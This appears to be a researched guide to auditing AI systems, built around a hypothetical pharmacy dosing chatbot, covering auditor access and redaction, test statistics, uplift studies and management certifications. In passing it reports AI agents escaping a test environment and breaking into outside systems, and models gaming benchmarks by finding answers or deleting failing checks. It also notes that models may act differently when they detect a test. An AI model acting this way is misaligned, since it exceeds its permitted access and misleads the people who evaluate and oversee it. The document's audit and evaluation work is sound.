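METR was judging an argument built from facts that Anthropic had chosen. It pointed out where those facts didn't support the argument, which shows that a review on these terms is worth having. But it had no way of noticing a damaging fact that the internal report left out.

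METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment rested on far more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By METR's own account, much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

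Redaction can be lighter than this. In its spring report on four companies, METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In March 2026, METR saw an unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and discussed Anthropic's redactions in its findings, which at least gives readers an outside opinion on what they are missing.

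Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their judgements. Outside scientists could then draw their own conclusions, rival companies could copy safety practices that work, and everyone could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She also doubts that there is much to audit yet in the strict sense, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute.

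Cotra's example is METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Goyal and colleagues stress the investigation's limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The two views are compatible, because readers can check how METR interpreted the evidence it had but can't make up for evidence it was unable to collect.

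### What developers fear and how to reassure them

Developers give three main reasons for limiting access. An auditor might leak trade secrets, give thieves a way to steal the model's weights, or see users' private information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of the company's computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

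The worry about security is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses. An auditor that holds the secrets of several developers would be a more attractive target than any one of them.

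Casper and colleagues reply that good precautions could reduce the risk to roughly what developers already accept from their own staff. Employees may even pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors do, since rival companies regularly try to hire them. Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used only queries to extract a model's training data or to train a copycat model.

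One precaution is to bring the auditors to the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this by sending more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks, although bank examiners answer to a regulator and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. On-site work is costly and suits only a few trusted people. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators who see a lot and a larger group of outsiders who see less but are more independent.

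Secure remote access could serve more auditors. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, runs the auditor's tests there, including tests that use the model's internals, and returns only the results. The auditor can first practise on a mock version of the model. Deciding which results are safe to release is difficult, because a determined user could reconstruct the weights from some of them. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else rules on the objection.

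Auditors also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model to answer them. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an attempt to protect both sides. In August 2026, thirty researchers led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, reported running a live evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which neither party had to reveal its secrets to the other. The trial was a useful proof of concept, but it used the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and answering private questions is simpler than fine-tuning or searching internal records.

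Confidentiality terms are the oldest of these answers. Financial auditors routinely see sensitive figures under non-disclosure clauses, common professional standards and laws against conflicts of interest. For AI audits, the terms on publication matter just as much. Under the October arrangement, EconoTimes reported, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it also decides what belongs in those categories. The independent referee whom Casper and colleagues propose for disputes over access could also rule on redactions.

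Privacy is probably the easiest objection to answer, at least for ordinary products. The pharmacy chain could remove names and addresses from its customers' conversations and let the auditor read them only on the chain's computers. She would lose little, because her criterion depends on the doses, not on who asked.

Some audits need less access than others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It suggests the highest level when a model is a large advance on its predecessors or when the decision to release it depends on the result. Unlike the AI Assurance Levels, this scale covers only what an auditor may see. For now, each developer chooses which level to grant. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December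 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Researchers who have no agreement

All these arrangements need the company's consent. A university researcher can test a public chatbot without asking the company by opening an account, but trying to provoke dangerous answers may break the terms of service. The company might then close the account or threaten to sue. These risks could discourage careful researchers more than malicious users, who have less to lose.

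Longpre and co-authors have proposed legal protection, usually called a safe harbour, for outsiders who test AI systems in good faith. A company that offered one would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed stated rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. The company would also need to promise not to suspend their accounts for this work, since researchers who are locked out of a chatbot can't test it.

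A safe harbour is easy for a developer to offer and reveals none of its secrets, but it provides only black-box access. Someone also has to decide which researchers are acting in good faith, and a company that decides alone could exclude its harshest critics. Independent researchers still have an advantage over an invited auditor because they use the same product as everyone else, and a company that doesn't know who they are can't prepare a better-behaved version for them.

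## Testing the system and stating what the results show

Once an auditor has negotiated access to the pharmacy chatbot, testing it mostly involves sending it questions and grading the answers. NIST has drafted guidance for this. It announced the first public draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. By early December, NIST had not listed a final version among its testing centre's updates. The draft is for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, including outside evaluators. It has three parts: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

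The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the draft and covers its first two parts for third-party evaluators. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Neither document quite fits the pharmacy audit, because both concentrate on automated benchmark tests. *Best Practice* also leaves out tests that evaluators build themselves and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The pharmacy auditor has to build her own test, and it has to measure how likely the model is to behave in a certain way. She can still follow most of their steps: define the quantity, choose or write the questions, set the conditions, run the test, grade the answers, analyse the grades and report the result.

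### Defining the quantity

The auditor first writes down what she wants to measure, which here is the share of dangerous answers among the chatbot's answers to a defined population of dosing questions. Her criterion limits this share to 1 in 1,000. She then has to ask whether her test would actually measure it. Researchers say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure.

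Suppose a vendor sells a "medication safety benchmark" made of 500 multiple-choice questions from pharmacists' licensing exams. A score of 95 percent would show that a chatbot has the pharmacology knowledge needed for the exam. But customers ask open-ended questions and often leave out important details, such as that the patient is six years old. The auditor would therefore need separate evidence that a chatbot with a high score also gives customers safe advice.

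Weak construct validity is common in AI benchmarks. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About half had a vague or contested definition of what they measured. Only 16 percent of the studies used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These benchmarks had all passed conference review, so an auditor has no reason to trust a benchmark just because it is well known. NIST has likewise complained that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

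The Network recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring in operational terms, list what they left out, and measure separate skills separately. To answer a parent's question safely, the chatbot must notice that the patient's age is missing, know the right dose, and express it in units the parent can measure. A single score mixes these skills, and a grader who fails every answer that omits "mg" may only be measuring notation.

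The auditor can also check the test by giving it to pharmacists and to a copy of the chatbot without its safety instructions. If their scores are similar, the test probably isn't measuring medication safety.

### Choosing questions and setting conditions

Public benchmarks save time and allow comparisons with other systems, but a model may have learned the answers in training. Keeping the test private reduces this risk. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST uses blind test data in an evaluation programme it launched in July 2026, which initially covers models that handle images as well as text. If a benchmark is so easy that every leading model scores 98 percent, a buyer can't use it to choose between them, although a regulator might still use it to check whether a product meets a minimum standard.

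Test conditions include everything other than the questions that affects the answers. One is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Another is reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The hosting company also matters, because some hosts compress a model to save money or limit how much text it can take in, which can make it perform worse. Even at a temperature of zero, a model's answers can vary between runs, partly because of how the host groups requests from different users.

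The right conditions depend on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know the most a model could do, for example to help a hacker, should look for the prompts and settings that bring out its best performance. The Network warns that evaluators often make the serious mistake of adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. It suggests dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the end. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large pool of questions needs a smaller share for tuning.

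The pharmacy auditor wants to know how the chatbot behaves for customers, so she should leave its prompts and settings unchanged. She still needs some spare questions, because she will probably revise her grading instructions after seeing the first answers.

### Running the test and grading the answers

A sensible auditor first runs a few dozen questions as a trial. She may find that the connection cuts off long answers, or that the chatbot performs far worse than its developer reported, which could mean she is testing a badly configured copy. For the full run, she keeps every question and answer, the model version and all the settings so that another auditor can trace or repeat the result.

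She should also read some of the conversations, because a model can earn a high score without doing the task. Models have looked up benchmark answers online, found solution files that testers left behind, and deleted the software checks they were failing. The pharmacy chatbot has few such opportunities, and if it sent every customer to a doctor, it would probably fail her second criterion, on helpful answers.

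Having two pharmacists grade 3,000 answers is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a second language model as the grader. The Network recommends checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. This works well when failures are common, but if they are rare, the sample will contain almost none of them. For example, if 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, 500 randomly chosen answers will contain an average of 0.5 dangerous ones, and the auditor will learn almost nothing about how many the grader misses. The auditor should therefore also give the grader a batch of answers that pharmacists have already judged dangerous, including subtle ones, and count how many it catches. Pharmacists should then review every answer that the grader flags in the real test.

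She also has to decide how to combine several answers to the same question. Programmers often use a measure called pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can run all the attempts and keep the one that works, but not a customer who asks once and takes the tablets. If a system answers correctly 80 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, its pass@5 score is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent, but it gets all five attempts right only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the time.

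### How many safe answers are enough

Suppose the chatbot gives no dangerous answers at all in the test. The auditor can't conclude that its rate is zero, but she can calculate the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, she needs this probability to be at most 5 percent when *p* is at the limit:

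(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001, the formula gives 2,994.2, so she needs 2,995 trials without a failure. She can also turn the formula round to find the upper bound on the rate after *n* trials without a failure:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

The calculation assumes that she drew the questions at random from the population in her criterion and that the grader catches every dangerous answer. If the grader misses one dangerous answer in ten, she needs 3,328 clean trials instead of 2,995. The result also applies only to the whole population. If 1 percent of the questions concern children, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 such questions, and 30 safe answers show only that the rate of dangerous answers for children is below about 9.5 percent. To test children's doses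 against the same limit, she needs another 2,995 questions about children.

A test that allows no failures can also fail good chatbots. A chatbot whose true rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would pass 2,995 trials only about 22 percent of the time. The auditor could instead run about 4,740 trials and allow one failure, which protects equally well against passing a bad chatbot. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 92 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when no failures are allowed.

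She must choose between these designs before she starts. If she plans 2,995 trials but would extend the test to 4,740 if she saw one failure, a chatbot exactly at the limit has a nearly 8 percent chance of passing, not 5 percent. She may widen the audit when something worries her, but she shouldn't keep extending the same test until the chatbot passes.

### Ten wordings of the same question

Writing 3,000 different dosing questions takes a lot of work, so the auditor might instead write 300 scenarios and ask about each in ten wordings. She would still have 3,000 answers, but they wouldn't be independent. If the chatbot answers correctly when first asked for a toddler's dose of ibuprofen, it will probably answer correctly in most of the other wordings, so the tenth answer adds less information than the first.

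Statisticians describe this similarity with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. At ρ = 0, a failure on one wording says nothing about the other nine. At ρ = 1, all ten succeed or fail together. With *m* wordings per scenario, the effective number of trials is approximately:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If the auditor assumes a correlation of 0.3, she divides her 3,000 trials by 3.7 (1 + 9 × 0.3), so they count as about 811 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound rises from 0.10 percent to about 0.37 percent, nearly four times the limit in her criterion.

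| Assumed correlation | Effective number of trials | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.3 | 811 | 0.37% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.99% |

The auditor can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every answer has the same grade. She has to estimate it from other results, such as those of an earlier version of the chatbot that made mistakes, or assume a cautious value and disclose it. The formula is also an approximation that works best when failures are less rare.

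She would do better to write more scenarios than to add wordings. At a correlation of 0.3, 300 scenarios can never count as more than 1,000 independent trials, however many ways she asks each one. About 1,110 scenarios in ten wordings each would be enough, as would 2,995 scenarios asked once. Both numbers would be too low if the scenarios resemble one another, for instance because a fifth of them concern paracetamol.

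With 300 scenarios, she could report that she found no dangerous answers in 3,000 conversations with a named version of the chatbot and that, assuming a correlation of 0.3, she is 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.37 percent. The true rate may well be below 1 in 1,000, but the test was too small to tell, so she could not report that the chatbot met the criterion or that it failed. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, sometimes without any visible sign, so her bound extends to real customers only as far as she can show that the chatbot couldn't distinguish the test from real use.

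### Reliability behind the average

Different wordings and repeated attempts are still useful because they show how reliable a system is. Two systems with the same average score can be unreliable in different ways. Suppose two chatbots each answer 97 percent of questions correctly, but one always gets the same 3 percent wrong, while the other has a 3 percent chance of error each time it answers any question. If an auditor asks each question ten times, the first chatbot will answer 97 percent of the questions correctly all ten times, and the second only 74 percent (0.97¹⁰). The pharmacy chain could make the first much safer by finding its weak topics and sending customers who ask about them to a pharmacist. It can't do that with the second, because any customer might get a wrong answer. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study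 the reliability of AI agents told NIST that accuracy alone is not enough.

NIST has published a method for telling these cases apart in AI 800-3, which came out on 19 February 2026 and is final, unlike AI 800-2. NIST's *New Report* describes how its staff analysed the results of 22 leading language models on three well-known benchmarks. A set of the models averaged about 83 percent on two groups of questions, one made up of word problems about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models tended to give consistent results on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, performance varied less between questions, but the models were less consistent on each one.

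The method uses generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The evaluator estimates both from the results and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. She can then see which questions were unusually hard and may find faulty ones among them. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or different questions may be hard for people and for models.

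AI 800-3 also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report the two as one. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions might have given a different score. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A pharmacy chain choosing between two such models would not have good evidence that the higher-scoring one would do better with customers.

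Many evaluators calculate a margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this method gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times can narrow the interval for generalised accuracy, and a mixed model can narrow it further if its extra assumptions hold.

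The pharmacy auditor wants to measure generalised performance, since customers will ask about situations outside her 300 scenarios. But a mixed model won't help her much if she finds no dangerous answers, because estimating how failures vary requires some failures. The simple bound is more useful for rare and serious errors. AI 800-3 provides a better analysis for more common problems, such as unhelpful refusals, than most published evaluations contain.

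### Comparing people with and without AI

All these tests examine the system's answers, but harm and benefit also depend on what people do with those answers. A parent may misread a correct dose, or notice that a wrong one looks odd and check the label. Uplift studies measure this directly by comparing how well people perform a task with and without AI. Governments and developers use them especially to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. NIST published the first draft of its guidance on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

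*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical difficulties of running uplift studies, based on interviews in mid-2025 with 16 researchers who had run them. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of which were randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't.

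For the pharmacy chatbot, an auditor might recruit parents and ask them all to choose doses for the same cases of sick children. Half would use the chatbot, and the other half would use the medicine's label and a search engine. The uplift is the chatbot group's success rate minus the other group's. Because it can be negative, Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer.

Many uplift studies are small. The 16 studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Suppose the auditor recruits 110 parents and gives half of them the chatbot. Of the 55 without it, 33 choose a safe dose, compared with 41 of the 55 with it. The difference is about 15 percentage points, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 points worse to 32 points better. She would need about 150 parents in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true improvement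 from 60 to 75 percent.

The auditor has to decide which tools the control group may use. If participants can use a search engine that writes AI answers, the study measures what the chatbot adds to another AI system. If the auditor bans all AI, she may be comparing the chatbot with a way of working that few people still follow. Participants can also easily break the rules on their phones. If a fifth of the control group secretly used the chatbot and benefited as much as the group assigned to it, a true uplift of 15 points would appear as 12.

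The system may change during a study that lasts for weeks, so early and late participants use different versions. Researchers can freeze one version, but their result may then describe a model that nobody uses by the time they publish. Participants also differ in how well they use AI. Training them reduces the differences, but the study then measures what trained people can do, and most of the pharmacy's customers are untrained. People who know they have the AI may also try harder, or rely on it more, because they expect it to help.

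A study can avoid all these problems and still answer the wrong question. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users perform with AI today and how well they would perform after a few more years of practice. Later performance matters greatly in deciding whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download, because the developer can't take them back. Misuse studies are also hard to make realistic. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they set safer tasks that stand in for parts of the process, but an attacker might take a route that none of those tasks covers.

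Outsiders often can't check how researchers dealt with these problems. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons, and published reports of uplift studies often omit important details of the method. An auditor who relies on a developer's uplift study should ask for the full design and the confidence interval. If the developer reports "no significant uplift" from 110 participants, she should compare the top of the confidence interval with the smallest uplift that would be dangerous. A study that can't rule out a 30-point increase in people's success rate at a step towards a biological weapon gives her little reason to call the model safe.

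## Examining how the organisation manages its AI

A test result covers only one version of the pharmacy chatbot. Customers who use the next version depend on the chain's checks before release, so an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about future versions has to examine the chain's controls, such as its rule that a pharmacist approves every version. She also has to find out who can change the chatbot's instructions outside working hours and who has the authority to switch it off, because she can't learn either from the chatbot's answers.

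### Whether a control is well designed and whether staff follow it

A control is well designed if it would prevent the harm whenever staff followed it. The chain's approval rule would be badly designed if it exempted changes to the chatbot's instructions, or if the pharmacist saw a list of changes but no sample answers. An auditor can judge most of this by reading the policy and following one release from request to launch.

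Checking whether staff follow the control takes more work, because the auditor has to cover a period of months. She can question staff, watch them, inspect records or carry out the control again herself. Staff answers are weak evidence, since people tend to describe the procedure as written. Records are better, but a signature doesn't show how carefully the pharmacist checked. To test that, the auditor could get management's consent to put a version with six planted dosing errors into the approval queue, make sure it can't reach customers, and see whether the pharmacist stops it.

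US accountants make the same distinction in SOC 2 reports, which cover the controls a service company uses to protect data and keep its systems running. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, so it doesn't show a buyer whether the company follows them. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

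### An early procedure for internal audits

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out SMACTR, an early procedure for auditing an AI product from inside the company that makes it, named after its five stages. The auditors compare the product with the company's stated principles before launch, when the company can still cancel it.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
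|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview findings, first failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Check that the product team's records exist | Checklist of records, model card, datasheet |
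| Testing | Try to provoke the failures on the list | Test results, chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs | Repair plan, design history file, summary report |

A model card records how a team built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet documents a dataset in the same way. Raji and colleagues borrowed the failure analysis, which is standard in aerospace, from safety engineering. The design history file comes from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to keep a record of each product's development.

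They worked through two invented projects. The first was a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. At the mapping stage, they raised concerns about autistic customers and people from cultures where smiling is less common, and the datasheet showed that about 78 percent of the faces in the training data belonged to people aged 45 or under. They proposed fixes including more varied training data and a screen asking for permission. The second project was a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where an error could separate a family or leave a child in danger. They thought the company might stall or cancel this project.

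The examples make the procedure easy to follow, but they aren't evidence that it works in a real company under pressure to launch. SMACTR also has no criteria for passing an audit. Raji and colleagues expected engineers to ask how close a system's error rates for different groups must be, and they suggested that the field develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests and could end up managing its reputation.

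SMACTR is now mostly of historical interest, though parts of it have lasted. Xiaoxuan Liu and co-authors adapted its stages for medical AI in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), and leading developers now routinely publish model cards, or longer "system cards", with their major models. An international standard now also requires internal audits, impact assessments and record-keeping, and an outsider can certify a company against it.

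### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, published that standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. According to NSF's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System*, clauses 4 to 10 cover topics from leadership and planning to performance evaluation and improvement, and Annex A lists controls for matters such as bias and data governance. A company can leave out an Annex A control if it gives its reasons in a "statement of applicability".

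The certifier audits the company in two stages. In stage 1 it mainly examines design, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* describes how LRQA, a certifier, reviews the company's AI policy, objectives and scope, grades any problems by severity and plans the second visit. In stage 2 the auditor looks for evidence that staff do what the documents describe. The trade site AI CERTs advises companies to run the system for at least three months beforehand so there are records to inspect. Surveillance audits follow each year. The company must also audit itself at planned intervals, and could use a procedure like SMACTR. ISO/IEC (2025) added a companion standard, 42006, with requirements for certifiers.

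If the pharmacy chain earned a certificate, customers would know that an outside body had found a working system for assessing AI risks, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes, but not how often the chatbot gives a dangerous dose. The standard sets no limit on error rates, and the chain sets its own objectives. The chain could choose a lax limit for dosing errors, document its reasons and follow its procedures perfectly, although a good auditor would challenge a limit that ignored an obvious danger. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly distinguishes the standard, which concerns an organisation's practices, from the EU's AI Act, which concerns individual AI systems.

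The certificate may not cover the product a buyer cares about. Aguardic, a vendor, warns that buyers see a certificate in a sales presentation and don't check what it covers. The chain might have certified only the department that uses AI to forecast warehouse stock. A buyer should read the scope statement and the statement of applicability before relying on the certificate.

### Checking one control

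The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has published more detailed instructions for auditors. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers companies that train AI models, so it would apply to the maker of the chatbot's underlying model, not to the pharmacy chain. One of its controls, AIS-04, requires a secure process for developing software, from the first requirements to daily operation.

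The auditor first assesses the control's design by interviewing the people who lead model development and reading the company's policies. She checks that the policies name an accountable official, that the company reviews them at least once a year and that they require AI-specific security tests.

To check whether staff follow the company's policy on testing models before release, an auditor needs a complete list of the models that the company developed or changed during the period. She compares the company's own register with training logs and deployment records to find any models missing from it. She then selects a representative sample and confirms that each model went through adversarial testing, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment. She also has to check the dates, because a test report dated after the launch doesn't meet the requirement.

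The auditor needs to sample from a complete list of the company's models. If she drew her sample from a folder of finished test reports instead, she would find a report every time, even if the company had not run the tests on half of its models.

The guidelines for this control don't specify a sample size or how thorough an adversarial test must be. Auditors can at least calculate what a given sample size would reveal. If 10 percent of releases skipped a required review and the auditor picks 25 releases at random, the probability that she picks none of the offending ones is:

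0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.072

She would therefore see a perfect record about 7 percent of the time. Rarer lapses are much easier to miss.

| Share of releases that skipped the review | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 2% | 60% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |

These figures hold only if the company made far more releases than she samples. If it made only 50 releases and five skipped the review, a random sample of 25 would miss all five about 2.5 percent of the time, but she could check all 50 instead.

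Staff probably skip reviews most often when they are in a hurry, so a sensible auditor would check every emergency release as well as her random sample. If she finds one skipped review among the 25 randomly chosen releases, she shouldn't report that 4 percent of all releases skipped review, because the true share could plausibly be as high as 18 percent (the upper bound at 95 percent confidence). She also needs to find out why the review was skipped, because a clerical slip and a manager's order call for different responses.

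### Paperwork and failures that start in organisations

Critics argue that management audits reward paperwork. A company can buy a set of policies from a consultant, and an auditor with limited time will check whatever is easiest. The crime laboratories that Jin and colleagues studied could count as compliant despite inadequate testing. Raji and colleagues saw a similar danger in checklists and recommended asking engineers how they assess a risk instead of whether they do. Such open questions produce better evidence but leave more to the auditor's judgement.

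The main reply is that many failures start in organisations. Raji and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who points out that decisions can each be correct from the point of view of the people making them and still together cause a failure. At the pharmacy chain, one team might shorten the chatbot's instructions to save money while another loosens a filter that had been blocking too many harmless questions. Each team could show that its change was safe by itself.

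Raji and colleagues also mention the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software was doing what its designers had specified, so testing it against the specification would not have revealed the problem. In a recent AI example, a configuration error let Anthropic's models break into outside systems, and nobody could have found the error by questioning the models.

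Such failures are a good reason to examine organisations, but the usual audits may not catch them. Boeing had plenty of documented procedures. Raji and colleagues say that internal audits have proved effective at controlling risk in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, but only as part of a wider system of required checks. AI companies have a much shorter track record.

An auditor can give organisations less reason to rely on paperwork by checking their controls against test results. If her own tests find a dozen dangerous answers in a version the pharmacist approved, the approval control isn't working, however complete the records are.

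### A controls report combined with tests of AI agents

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, announced a certification that combines both kinds of evidence. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It pairs a SOC 2 report with AIUC's own framework, AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The certification is still being piloted, and the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, expects a full launch in early 2027. The SOC 2 criteria may change at about the same time. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA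 is taking comments on a revision until 15 January 2027.

AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and has more than 50 controls, covering areas including security, reliability and data protection. An accredited auditor examines the company's policies and procedures, while AIUC tests the agent itself. The tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and are repeated at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit firms, has AIUC-1 certification, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Together, the three give a buyer evidence about how the company manages AI, whether its general controls worked over a period and how its agents behaved under attack. The buyer would still need to find out how often the agents make ordinary mistakes in her own kind of work.

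In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence but has reservations. AIUC-1 doesn't define an "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses the auditor. Documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and harm to society, so the objection about paperwork applies to AIUC-1 too.

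Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave inflated ratings to products whose issuers paid them. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because their company would bear losses on the agents it certifies. They do have that incentive, but only for vendors who buy the insurance and harms that the policy covers. The AICPA's involvement brings in an established professional body, but the conflict of interest remains as long as AIUC keeps all four roles.

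Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered. They should also ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

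## Reporting the findings and checking again after changes

After testing the pharmacy chatbot and examining the chain's controls, the auditor has to explain her findings to people who weren't there. A regulator or an insurer should be able to tell from her report what she checked and how far to trust her conclusion, and the chain should know exactly what to fix.

### The contents of a usable report

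A usable report has at least eight parts.

| Part | What the auditor might write about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Criteria | At most 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 overall, with the same limit for children's doses; who set the limits, and when |
| Version tested | The underlying model, the chain's instructions, filters and reference documents, and the dates of the test |
| Access | The chain allowed unlimited questions and showed its approval records, but refused to share logs of real conversations |
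| Methods | Where the questions came from, how many there were, who graded the answers and how |
| Findings | Each failure, with its severity, its frequency and the steps that reproduce it |
| Limits | English only; no conversations longer than ten messages |
| The chain's reply | Its response to each finding, in its own words |
| Repairs | What the chain will fix, by what date, and who will check |

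Readers often need to know what the auditor had access to before they can judge the value of her verdict. If she leaves out the chain's refusal to share its logs, they may assume that she saw them. She should record each refusal, the chain's reason for it and the findings it affects.

She should rank findings by how much harm they could do and how many customers they could reach. Their frequency in her test is a poor guide, because she may have deliberately included many rare questions. An answer that doubles an infant's dose is critical even if she saw it only once, and within a day the chain might have to stop the chatbot from answering questions about infants. Fixing a missing reminder to read the label could wait a month.

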